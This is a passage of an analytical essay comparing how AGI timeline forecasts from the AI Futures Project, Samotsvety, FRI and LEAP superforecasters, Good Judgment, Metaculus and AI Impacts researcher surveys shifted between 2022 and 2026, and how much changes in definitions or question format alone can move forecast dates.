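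Those are still large changes for nine months, and the newspapers reported the direction correctly. The project also admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, but the title stayed the same. The subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", gave attentive readers some warning.

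Coverage could also mislead readers about why the forecast had lengthened. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* discussed the longer forecast alongside AI's uneven progress and weakness at practical tasks. Most of the model's change came from the corrections, although Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

### The shorter forecasts of 2026

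Three months after the new model came out, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters' AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

New evidence accounted for much more of this revision than of the last one. METR had published updated measurements that showed a faster trend, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the rapid growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The project also cited rapid revenue growth from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

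Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from a time horizon of three years to one year because a new system, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This was a judgement, since METR's data can't show which threshold is right.

Assuming a steady trend, we can roughly estimate how much each change mattered. If the current 80% horizon is one hour, a horizon of three years of work is 12.6 doublings away, which takes 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one year cuts the wait at the new pace to 44 months. The faster doubling time accounts for 19 of the 25 months saved, and the lower threshold for six. If we calculate the effect of the lower threshold first, it accounts for nine months.

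Lifland's revision points the same way. His date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the project reports no change to his threshold.

FutureSearch moved less. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one forecaster brought his date for a superhuman coder forward from 2032 to 2031. He noted that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic had all drifted towards FutureSearch's later date during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back". He changed his date mostly because recent events, such as Anthropic's decision to restrict access to a model that was very good at hacking, resembled the scenario, and he didn't rerun the model. His starting date of 2032 was the model's result from April 2025, while FutureSearch's overall forecast had been 2033.

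The AI Futures Project published its next revision on 16 August 2026, and both forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier. The revision added two ways of estimating when coding will be automated, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI.

Kokotajlo's median guesses for uplift were that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Under these guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in spring 2028, close to the date he had given in April.

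Kokotajlo found the agreement between the methods somewhat reassuring. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views. The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The team had been unclear about this before, so a small shift since April could reflect the clearer assumption as well as any new evidence.

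## Same people, different definitions: how far wording moves the date

Samotsvety changed its definition of AGI between its two rounds, and FRI's superforecasters faced a different test in 2026 than in 2022. To judge such revisions, we need to know how far a new definition alone can move a date. The best evidence comes from groups that answered several questions about advanced AI at about the same time, because new AI systems are unlikely to explain the differences among a group's answers.

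### The tournament's superforecasters

After FRI's 2022 tournament, 78 of its superforecasters answered two questions about AI by 2070 in the same questionnaire. AGI meant "any scenario in which cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or an equally profound transformation. Transformative AI (TAI) meant the same jump of more than 15% in world output as in the tournament's growth question. Hadshar reports these medians:

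| By 2070 | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| TAI | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Ratio of odds | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The superforecasters' odds for AGI were almost four times their odds for TAI, while the AI experts' odds for AGI were only 1.4 times their odds for TAI. The superforecasters seem to have doubted that even AI able to do everyone's job would make the economy grow that fast, while more of the experts expected it to. The correction needed to turn an AGI forecast into a TAI forecast therefore depends on who is forecasting.

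The forecast also depends on how forecasters define TAI. Samotsvety defined it as AI that only had to match the effect of the Industrial Revolution, and gave it an 81% chance by 2100, against 73% for AGI. Unlike the AGI forecast, the TAI forecast was conditional on no earlier catastrophe. If Samotsvety's members put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10%, that would explain the whole difference, since 90% of 81% is about 73%.

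During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered FRI's survey gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", FRI's combined test of conversation, general knowledge, programming and an Atari game. So they thought advanced AI was more likely than not by 2070, but gave AGI only a 13% chance by then. Their odds for advanced AI were at least 6.7 times their odds for AGI.

Differences other than wording could also help explain this gap. At most 34 superforecasters had given a date for advanced AI, so most of the 78 in the survey hadn't, and the survey didn't include the tournament's discussion or rewards. ChatGPT's release probably doesn't explain the gap, because if anything it should have raised the answers given later, which were lower.

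FRI also asked for a year in the tournament and a probability in the survey, and the format can affect the answer. But the tournament also asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 imply a probability of 42% to 50% by 2070, depending on how we interpolate. Those odds are still five to seven times the odds they gave AGI in the survey.

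FRI produced some estimates of TAI indirectly, by putting the superforecasters' tournament forecasts of things like spending on AI into other people's models. Cotra's biological anchors model gave about a 35% chance that the computing power for TAI would be attainable by 2070. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a 53% chance of TAI by then, using a model from Epoch AI. When FRI asked the superforecasters directly, they gave 3.8%. The models defined TAI differently, and most of their assumptions weren't the superforecasters' own, so Hadshar warns against reading the biological anchors result as their view.

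The superforecasters' answers varied even when the question was always about "AGI". About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed with the statement "AGI will arise within the next 50 years". Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Fifty years from 2022 is 2072, and two extra years can't plausibly explain such large differences. The statement doesn't define AGI, so some people may have had an easier test in mind. Others may have ticked "agree" even though they thought the chance was only, say, 40%.

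### Good Judgment and Metaculus

Good Judgment's panel gave Carlsmith's APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 and AGI a 40% chance, a sixfold difference in odds. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith left open whether the definitions justify such a large gap.

Some gap is clearly justified. AGI has to do far more than an APS system, and it has to exist, while an APS system only has to be possible and affordable to build. Someone who expects automated scientists in 2050 and automated plumbers in 2090 could reasonably give both answers.

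If the yearly chance of an APS system is constant, an 80% chance by 2070 implies a median of about 2043. The panel's median for AGI, calculated in a similar way, was about 2084. The APS median would be closer to 2050 if its probability curve rose as slowly at first as the AGI curve. Either way, the panel's forecasts for the two milestones, made in the same month, were roughly 35 to 40 years apart.

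Metaculus has two AGI questions, and their median dates were 12 years apart when FRI's tournament closed on 31 October 2022. Hadshar reports that the median was 2028 for the easier version, known as "weak AGI", and 2040 for the stricter one.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has run something close to a controlled experiment on wording in its surveys of AI researchers. In 2023, it asked some participants when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. It assigned the questions at random, so differences in who was in each group are unlikely to explain much of a large gap between their answers.

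*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, based on 1,714 responses, and every occupation by 2116, based on 774. The gap between the two dates is 69 years, compared with 75 in 2016 and 104 in 2022. It was still 56 years in the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

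This is stranger than the gap between APS systems and AGI. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

AI Impacts told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, but 80,000 Hours suggests they may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood. Both questions also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the definition doesn't require economic deployment. A review of AGI forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), nevertheless describes full automation of labour as requiring deployment as well as capability. Respondents in a hurry may still have thought about priests or slow adoption, and so answered a different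 question from the one AI Impacts asked.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possibility they mention is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably can't explain the whole gap. Suppose machines have an 80% to 90% chance of doing every task by 2116 if science continues. Respondents would have to see roughly a 40% chance of a disaster stopping AI first to bring that down to 50%.

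They also point to the earlier questions, which asked respondents to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

The gap was much smaller, only ten years, at the start of the curves. The researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and the same chance of machines doing every occupation by 2037. When a curve rises slowly, a moderate difference in probability can put many decades between the dates. The researchers put the chance for tasks by 2047 at 50% and the chance for occupations at about 15%, so the odds differed by a factor of between five and six, close to the factor for Good Judgment's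 panel.

The 2116 date also depends on how AI Impacts processed the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Participants who gave probabilities for set dates usually considered dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 2116 median lies decades beyond the last of these, so it relies heavily on the shape of the fitted curves.

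### A year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the researchers gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and half gave probabilities for set years. In 2023, with the same definition of HLMI, the researchers who gave years put the 50% point at 2040, and those who gave probabilities put it at 2057.

The effect can be as large as some of the revisions in elite forecasts. If we assume a constant yearly chance, a median of 17 years implies a 56% chance within 20 years, and a median of 34 years implies 33%. These odds differ by a factor of 2.5, while Samotsvety's odds of AGI by 2042 doubled between its two rounds. Samotsvety asked for probabilities by set dates in both rounds, so the form of the answer doesn't explain its revision.

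In January 2023 its members gave both forms at once, which may have helped them notice contradictions. In the table that Yagudin and colleagues published, F8 gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a median year of 2050, which match exactly. F1 gave 10% by 2028, 39% by 2030 and 50% by 2034. These answers fit together less well, because they put 29 percentage points into two years and only 11 into the next four. Even skilled forecasters who can see all their answers don't necessarily have one smooth curve in mind.

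### When the wording stays roughly the same

Samotsvety, in September 2022, and FRI's superforecasters, in the survey after the tournament, answered questions based on the labour-substitution definition that Beckstead and colleagues wrote for the Future Fund, or on a very similar one. Good Judgment's panel very probably did too, in May 2023.

Samotsvety's post summarised Beckstead and colleagues' definition in slightly different terms and linked to the full version. Beckstead and colleagues required AI to transform the world as much as replacing all labour for $25 an hour would. AI didn't have to replace every job, and they gave emotional support as an example of one it could leave to humans. Causing human extinction would automatically count.

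FRI's wording, as Hadshar quotes it, has no hourly price and none of those additions, so some superforecasters may have thought that AI had to replace every job. But it counts cheap AI that could replace all labour as AGI even if the world hasn't been transformed yet, which makes the test easier to meet. These differences are small and partly cancel out.

The answers are much further apart than the texts.

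| Group | Date of forecast | AGI by 2042 or 2043 | AGI by 2070 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | 32% | about 54% (interpolated) | 73% |
| FRI's superforecasters | November 2022 to February 2023 | – | 13% | – |
| Good Judgment's panel | May 2023 | 12% | 40% | 60% |

Compared with FRI's superforecasters, Samotsvety gave about eight times the odds of AGI by 2070, and the Good Judgment panel gave about 4.5 times the odds. The chance of AGI reaches 13% by about 2030 in Samotsvety's forecast (assuming a constant yearly chance), by about 2044 in the Good Judgment panel's, and by 2070 in that of FRI's superforecasters.

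New AI systems probably don't explain much of this, since Samotsvety gave the highest probabilities before ChatGPT came out. GPT-4 may have raised the Good Judgment panel's figures above those of FRI's superforecasters, but the panel's discussion of Carlsmith's report may also have raised them.

The panel may also have been influenced by the Future Fund's published forecasts. Nick Beckstead gave the same figure for 2100 as the panel. He described his probability curve as roughly a trapezoid, with about twice as much weight at the start of the century as at the end, which implies about 41% by 2070, compared with the panel's 40%. The match could easily be a coincidence, and the panel was clearly more sceptical than Beckstead about the period before 2043.

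Two groups of superforecasters answered roughly the same question within about six months of each other, yet their odds differed by a factor of 4.5. That is a bigger gap than the one between the odds FRI's superforecasters gave for AGI and for TAI. A change of panel is therefore as much a concern as a change of definition when comparing an old forecast with a new one.

### Testing the 80,000 Hours summary

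80,000 Hours' table lists the year by which each of its five groups gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving. That year is 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety and 2047 for the tournament's superforecasters. 80,000 Hours describes all three as using the same definition.

Metaculus, FRI and Samotsvety used different tests for AGI. All three included an adversarial conversation, which was Samotsvety's only requirement. Metaculus also required robotic abilities, and FRI also required programming and an Atari game.

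Correcting the mistake makes the disagreement between Metaculus and the tournament's superforecasters look larger. One tournament team noted at the time that FRI's question was easier to satisfy than Metaculus's, so people with the same views should have given it an earlier date. Instead, on the day the tournament closed, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and Metaculus's was 2040.

The table also mixes forecasts from different times. Its Metaculus figure is from January 2025, two years after Samotsvety's and more than two years after the tournament's. Much of the difference between Metaculus and Samotsvety may come from what happened in those two years, so the table doesn't show that Metaculus users were always more optimistic.

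The figures for the tournament and Samotsvety aren't quite what the forecasters said, but the differences are small. FRI asked for the years by which advanced AI had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of arriving, so someone must have estimated the 25% year from those answers. A straight line between 5% in 2035 and 50% in 2060 gives 2046, close to the 2047 in the table and the 2048 in the article's text. For Samotsvety, 80,000 Hours gives a probability of about 28% by 2030, but the forecasters' own average was 31%. The 28% figure matches a calculation by Atkinson, who fitted a curve to each person's answers while updating Epoch AI's review. The direct answers also reach 25% in about 2029.

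The claim that every group shortened its estimates is harder to defend. It holds for the researchers, whom AI Impacts asked about HLMI in the same words in 2022 and 2023, and for Metaculus, although its forecasters could change. Samotsvety's dates also moved earlier, but under a new definition. For the tournament's superforecasters, 80,000 Hours has only one date, from 2022, which can't show a revision. The only AI question that FRI repeated in identical words after the tournament was about economic growth, and it got almost the same answer.

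Superforecasters probably did shorten their estimates later, judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey. So 80,000 Hours may have been right about them, but its table didn't contain the evidence. The article's more cautious conclusion, that experts' forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030, doesn't depend on the definitions being the same.

### How large a revision must be

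When the same group answered about two different milestones, its odds usually differed by a factor of between 1.4 and seven. Wording alone could therefore explain a revision of less than about sevenfold if the definition changed as much as it did between FRI's "advanced AI" and its AGI. Judging by Good Judgment's panel, such a change could also move the median date by about 40 years. The researchers' gap of 69 years is larger, but it partly reflects answers that contradict each other. These are rough limits from a handful of cases, and a much smaller revision can be convincing if the two definitions are similar.

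Samotsvety roughly doubled its odds by 2042, a revision well below the limit. A delay of about 12 years between AI passing the conversation test and transforming the economy would explain the whole revision. FRI's superforecasters seem to have expected a much longer gap, since they put advanced AI at 2060 and gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. Samotsvety's instruction to read the test in spirit should have made the effect smaller for its own members, but nobody knows by how much.

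Eli Lifland's 12-year revision between 2022 and early 2024 is also small enough that a new definition could explain it. But he thought GPT-4 and other fast progress had probably caused it, and a forecaster's explanation can be better evidence of the cause than the size of the revision.

A harder test should push the date later. FRI's superforecasters moved their date six years earlier between 2022 and 2026, even though the later test looks harder. That makes their shift more difficult to attribute to wording than Samotsvety's two-decade shift.

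## Did the elite teams move faster than Metaculus and AI researchers?

Samotsvety probably revised its AGI forecast faster than AI researchers did. Superforecasters seem to have been slower than both the researchers and Metaculus users, at least until 2025. Metaculus users moved their dates furthest, but mostly before ChatGPT came out. Metaculus and AI Impacts are useful benchmarks for speed because they asked large groups the same AGI question repeatedly over several years, while few elite teams asked their forecasters the same question even twice.

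### The two Metaculus questions

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their answers as often as they like. The site scores users for accuracy and combines their answers into a community prediction.

A user called Anthony opened the older of its two AGI questions in January 2020. The original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, required a single system that could:

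- pass a Turing test of the standard needed for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on Winograd puzzles, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

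Anthony chose tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. Metaculus later replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" in the title with "weakly general AI".

The second question, on the "first general AI system", opened in August 2020 and sets a harder test. According to the criteria copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, the system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can also send images and audio files. It must also have expertise in many fields and enough robotic skill to assemble things from instructions. But 80,000 Hours points out that the test leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas, so an AI could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

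The site's forecasts aren't always consistent with each other. On 30 October 2025, the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) also showed a forecast that superintelligent AI would follow weakly general AI by about 33 months. Added to that day's median of October 2027, this gives July 2030, nearly three years before the site's median for a general AI system. But only 332 people had answered the question about superintelligence, against about 1,800 for general AI, and medians from different groups need not be consistent. Some users may also expect AI to surpass people at desk work long before it meets the general question's robotics requirement.

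### Most of the fall came before ChatGPT

The early readings below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and from Hadshar, and the December 2024 reading comes from 80,000 Hours. The later ones come from saved copies of Anthony's question and of its companion, Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). The aggregator Longterm Wiki kept two of those copies. The last row comes from Metaculus's list of questions.

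| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring or early summer 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 |
| 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
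| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| By April 2026 | 11 April 2028 | – |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The Decoder's article is undated, but it mentions Microsoft researchers' verdict on GPT-4, so it came out after mid-March 2023. The Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted it on 18 July. The article's figures for "about a year ago" must therefore date from roughly March to July 2022.

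Most of the Metaculus community's shift toward earlier dates came before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. A few weeks after GPT-4's release, The Decoder reported that the community had brought its date for general AI forward by about 25 years within a year, probably because of recent advances in language models. But according to Hadshar's reading from thirty days before ChatGPT, the date for weakly general AI had already moved about 14 of the 17 years it would move in that period, and the date for general AI about 17 of the 26.

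The cause of the fall is harder to identify. The question on weakly general AI had about 20 forecasters at the start and 747 by the time of The Decoder's article, and people who joined in 2022 may have expected AGI sooner than those who were already there. Even if all the earlier forecasters changed their minds, neither The Decoder nor Hadshar records which AI systems persuaded them.

### Before and after each release

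**ChatGPT and GPT-4.** The table has no reading between these two releases, so we can only measure the change across both. From October 2022 to the first half of 2023, the date for weakly general AI moved about two years earlier, and the date for general AI, the harder question, moved about nine. The timing is consistent with the releases having caused the change. But the date for general AI had already moved almost twice as far in the months before ChatGPT, so forecasters evidently didn't need either release to make a large revision.

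Metaculus's median date for general AI changed little around the release of OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. It was October 2031 in the first half of 2023 and still 2031 in December 2024. An undated copy from Metaculus, with fewer forecasters than the February 2025 copy, gives November 2031. The median could have moved earlier in September 2024 and moved back by December, but these readings don't suggest that it did.

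Between the December 2024 reading and 22 February 2025, the median moved about a year earlier, to April 2030. OpenAI's presentation of o3 in December may have caused the shift, since o3 was the first public model in the series that looked like a big step beyond o1. By 9 August, almost four months after the full model came out, the median had moved more than two years later.

The August forecast of July 2032 was recorded two days after GPT-5's release, but the previous reading is from February, so most of the move to a later date probably had other causes. Metaculus's forecasts for weakly general AI are a much better test of GPT-5's effect. The median was 2 May 2027 on 18 July and 19 April 2027 on 31 August, more than three weeks after the release. Only 11 people joined a crowd of 1,663 between those dates, so newcomers are very unlikely to have hidden a big revision by everyone else. Users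 seem to have found GPT-5 roughly what they expected, unless many of them hadn't returned to the page.

Comparing forecasts before and after a release can show little more than when they changed. Between 9 August and 30 October 2025, the median date for general AI moved 11 months later, although none of the five releases happened in that period. So a one-year move around o3's release is weak evidence that o3 caused it. Forecasters may also have expected a release for months and changed their dates before it happened.

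Metaculus also doesn't record why its median moves. By October 2025, users could vote on "key factors" that might bring the date forward or push it back. Of the two with the most votes, one was a joke about an art school in Vienna and the other was a Chinese war over Taiwan.

### A date that stays two or three years away

The median forecast date for weakly general AI was 2028 in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and August 2028 in the latest reading, from July 2026. The expected wait therefore fell from five or six years to two.

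From the first half of 2023 to July 2026, a little over three years, the median date slipped by more than two and a half years. It was always about two or three years away, as it would be if the system had the same chance of arriving each year.

The question's conditions probably explain much of why the date kept slipping even as AI improved enormously. A model trained on much of the internet is likely to have seen more than ten SAT exams, and its developers have little reason to train a version without them just to resolve a forecasting question. They would also need to have the same system play an Atari game from 1984. A demonstration or a credible claim by the developers can resolve the question, but someone has to care enough to make one. In July 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 28 December. The question was still open seven months after that.

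For these reasons, the later forecasts on weakly general AI are a poor measure of how quickly users respond to new AI systems. The harder question is a better measure, though its robotics requirement may make it less sensitive to progress in language models.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in almost the same way since 2016. Grace and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 results, and Portfolio reports the December 2024 results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

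| Survey | Researchers in the sample | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, a difference too small to matter.

In 2016 the date had been 2061. Researchers moved their HLMI date one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 15 months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during those 15 months, but so did two widely publicised letters about AI safety. 80,000 Hours concludes that the researchers were "just as surprised as everyone else" by ChatGPT and language models.

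The surveys used nearly the same questions but sampled different people. Each went to researchers who had recently published at leading conferences, and the 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues held similar views to the others, so widening the survey probably didn't cause the shift. A change in the field is harder to rule out. If language models attracted many young researchers who expected HLMI soon, the median could have moved earlier without anyone revising a forecast.

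Whether researchers gave probabilities or years can't explain the shift either. Even those who gave probabilities in 2023, which tended to produce later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 answers. Among researchers who gave years, Grace and colleagues found that the change was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

AI researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. On average the dates moved one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. Most of these dates were already close, so there was less room to bring them forward. The 13-year shift therefore describes researchers' views of the 2040s and 2050s better than their views of the next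 few years.

The December 2024 survey took place three months after o1-preview's release and in the month OpenAI presented o3. Its forecast date was five years earlier than the 2023 survey's, but the survey can't show whether reasoning models or 14 months of steady progress caused the change. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 responses, some of which it removed because the respondents had been invited by mistake.

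Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. These researchers had seen the most of the new models and might have given earlier dates. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. If either bias was about equally strong in two surveys, it wouldn't much affect the change between them, but company researchers seem to have become more under-represented over time.

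### A release that lengthened a forecast

New models sometimes lead forecasters to expect AGI later. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt explained why GPT-5 had this effect on him. At the start of 2025, he had given a 25% chance that AI could automate all of AI research and development by the start of 2029, and about 50% by the start of 2033. After GPT-5, he lowered these to 15% and 45%.

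He had thought progress in 2025 might be very fast, with models reaching a time horizon of eight hours at a 50% success rate by August. Instead he found it was about 50% faster than the historical rate. METR's time horizon had doubled roughly every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically, and even that speedup could have been a single jump due to o3. None of the several models trained on a much larger scale than GPT-4, including GPT-5, had produced a very large leap.

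Greenblatt's new forecast starts from a doubling time of 170 days. At that pace, AI would need 8.6 doublings, or about four years, to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require a doubling time of 96 days, and he gave that only a 25% chance. He thought AI would then still need well over a year to automate research engineering, and somewhat longer to automate the rest of AI research.

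He also considered the opposite conclusion, that automation by 2033 should have become more likely because progress had been at least as fast as the trend, which made the trend look more trustworthy. He accepted that this was reasonable but thought the missing leap outweighed it. A commenter asked whether he was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. This objection is weaker because he had used eight months of results, not just GPT-5.

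Other forecasters also moved their dates later in 2025. Metaculus's median for general AI shifted later by about three years between February and October, and Eli Lifland's AGI median by four years between April and November. Both then moved earlier in early 2026. The AI Futures Project attributed much of its own shift to later dates to corrections to its model. Metaculus users had no reason to make the same change unless they were following the project's forecasts, as some surely were.

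### All the groups in one table

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots medians from 13 people, FutureSearch and Metaculus on one chart, at up to four dates between 2023 and April 2026. The chart is about the automation of most cognitive labour, but the Metaculus question is about a set of tests that includes robotics. Lee (2026) compares three AGI forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score such forecasts, and objects that the *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

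The next table therefore includes the milestone for each change, and whether the people and the question stayed the same.

| Group | Period | Milestone | Change | Same people? | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Spring to October 2022 | General AI system | 17 years earlier | Open crowd | Yes |
| Metaculus | October 2022 to July 2026 | General AI system | 7 to 8 years earlier | Open crowd | Yes |
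| Metaculus | October 2022 to July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Almost none | Open crowd | Yes |
| AI researchers | Summer 2022 to October 2023 | HLMI | 13 years earlier | New sample | Yes |
| AI researchers | October 2023 to December 2024 | HLMI | 5 years earlier | New sample | Yes |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 to January 2023 | AGI by 2042 | Odds × 2.1 | Mostly | No |
| Good Judgment's panel | September 2022 to May 2023 | APS systems by 2070 | Odds × 1.9 | Partly | Yes |
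| FRI's superforecasters | October 2022 to early 2023 | Growth above 15% by 2100 | Odds × 1.1 | Partly | Yes |
| FRI's superforecasters | October 2022 to spring 2026 | "Advanced AI", then AGI | About 6 years earlier | No | No |
| LEAP's superforecasters | Summer 2025 to spring 2026 | AI's importance by 2040 | Up 0.39 levels | Yes | Yes |
| LEAP's experts | Summer 2025 to spring 2026 | AI's importance by 2040 | Up 0.20 levels | Yes | Yes |
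| Eli Lifland | July 2022 to January 2024 | AGI | 12 years earlier | Yes | Roughly |
| Ryan Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | Automated AI research by 2029 | Odds × 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

### Who moved faster

Three of the groups started with similar forecasts for 2042. In September 2022, Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance by that year. The researchers' forecasts from that summer imply about 29% for HLMI, assuming a straight line between their 12% by 2030 and 40% by 2050. Metaculus's median of mid-2057 implies about a third, assuming a constant yearly chance.

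All three eventually gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2042, but at different times. Metaculus's median was already 2040 on 31 October 2022. Samotsvety reached that point in January 2023, and the researchers in December 2024. Each group was forecasting something slightly different, so a gap of a few months means little, but the gap of almost two years between Samotsvety and the researchers is harder to dismiss.

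The main reason to doubt that Samotsvety moved faster is that it changed its definition. If we assume that AI would transform the economy five years after passing the conversation test, the team's odds rose by a factor of about 1.5 in four and a half months. The researchers' odds for 2042 rose by a factor of about 1.6 in 15 months. Samotsvety was therefore probably faster, unless its members expected a delay closer to 12 years, which would explain their whole revision.

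The published forecasts don't show whether Samotsvety moved faster than Metaculus. The team's mean date in January 2023 was 2041, about where Metaculus had been in October. Samotsvety may have caught up with Metaculus, whose forecast its members could see, or it may have reached a similar view independently. Metaculus moved another nine years by the middle of 2023, but Samotsvety published no later date to compare with that move.

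Superforecasters revised their date more slowly than the researchers did. Their date moved about six years earlier in three and a half years, while the researchers' date moved 18 years earlier in two and a half. If the harder test used in 2026 hid part of the revision, the superforecasters' date might have moved 17 years, but that would still be slower unless the test's wording hid even more. Good Judgment's panel nearly doubled its odds within eight months, but the discussion and the new panellists could explain that increase.

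The comparison between superforecasters and Metaculus depends on the starting date. From October 2022 to 2026, both groups moved their dates earlier by a similar number of years. Metaculus's date was about 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' at the start and about 22 years earlier at the end. Comparing the number of years makes the superforecasters look faster than they were, because they started with a much longer wait. Their expected wait fell from about 37 years to 28, while Metaculus's fell from about 17 years to six. Measured from spring 2022, Metaculus moved its date by about 25 years, mostly just before or during FRI's tournament.

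LEAP's surveys are good evidence that superforecasters were no longer the slow group. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance by about twice as much as its experts did. This is the only comparison in the table that tracks the same people on the same question over the same period for both groups. However, it concerns AI's importance rather than a date, and it begins after all but one of the five releases, so it can't change the ranking for 2022 to 2024. Metaculus's median for general AI barely moved between August 2025 and March 2026.

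Lifland moved his median from 2050 to 2038 in 18 months, about the same pace as the researchers. Because he started from an earlier date than they did, his expected wait halved, from 28 years to 14, while theirs fell by about a third.

### Caution or failure to respond

A group that changes its forecast slowly may be ignoring either hype or evidence. Some of FRI's superforecaster teams mentioned in 2022 that other people's dates had moved earlier, but the superforecasters still settled on 2060. If the shift to earlier dates on Metaculus mostly reflected a change in mood or in who was forecasting, they were right not to follow it.

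Metaculus forecasts offer some support for this kind of caution. In the first half of 2023, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in January 2026. That month passed with the question still open, and the median went back to 2028. A forecaster who said 2028 in October 2022 and never changed it would have avoided moving the date more than two years earlier and then back again.

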